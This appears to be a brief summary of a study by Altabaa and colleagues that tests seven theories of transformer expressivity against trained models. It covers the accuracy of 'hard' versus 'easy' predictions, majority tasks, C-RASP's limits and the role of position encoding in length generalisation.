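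Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. An "easy" prediction often rests on hand-built weights that training may not find. Some "hard" predictions were also wrong. Theories in which each head attends to a single position imply that majority is hard, but transformers learned it and handled longer inputs than those in training. C-RASP cannot express attention that depends on content, and Altabaa and colleagues prove that its programs for one retrieval task must be exponentially large, although softmax transformers solve the task efficiently. A sample bound that grows with program size is therefore useless for a task that transformers can learn. None of the seven theories accounts for position encoding, which strongly affected whether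 a model handled longer inputs, and different tasks needed different encodings.
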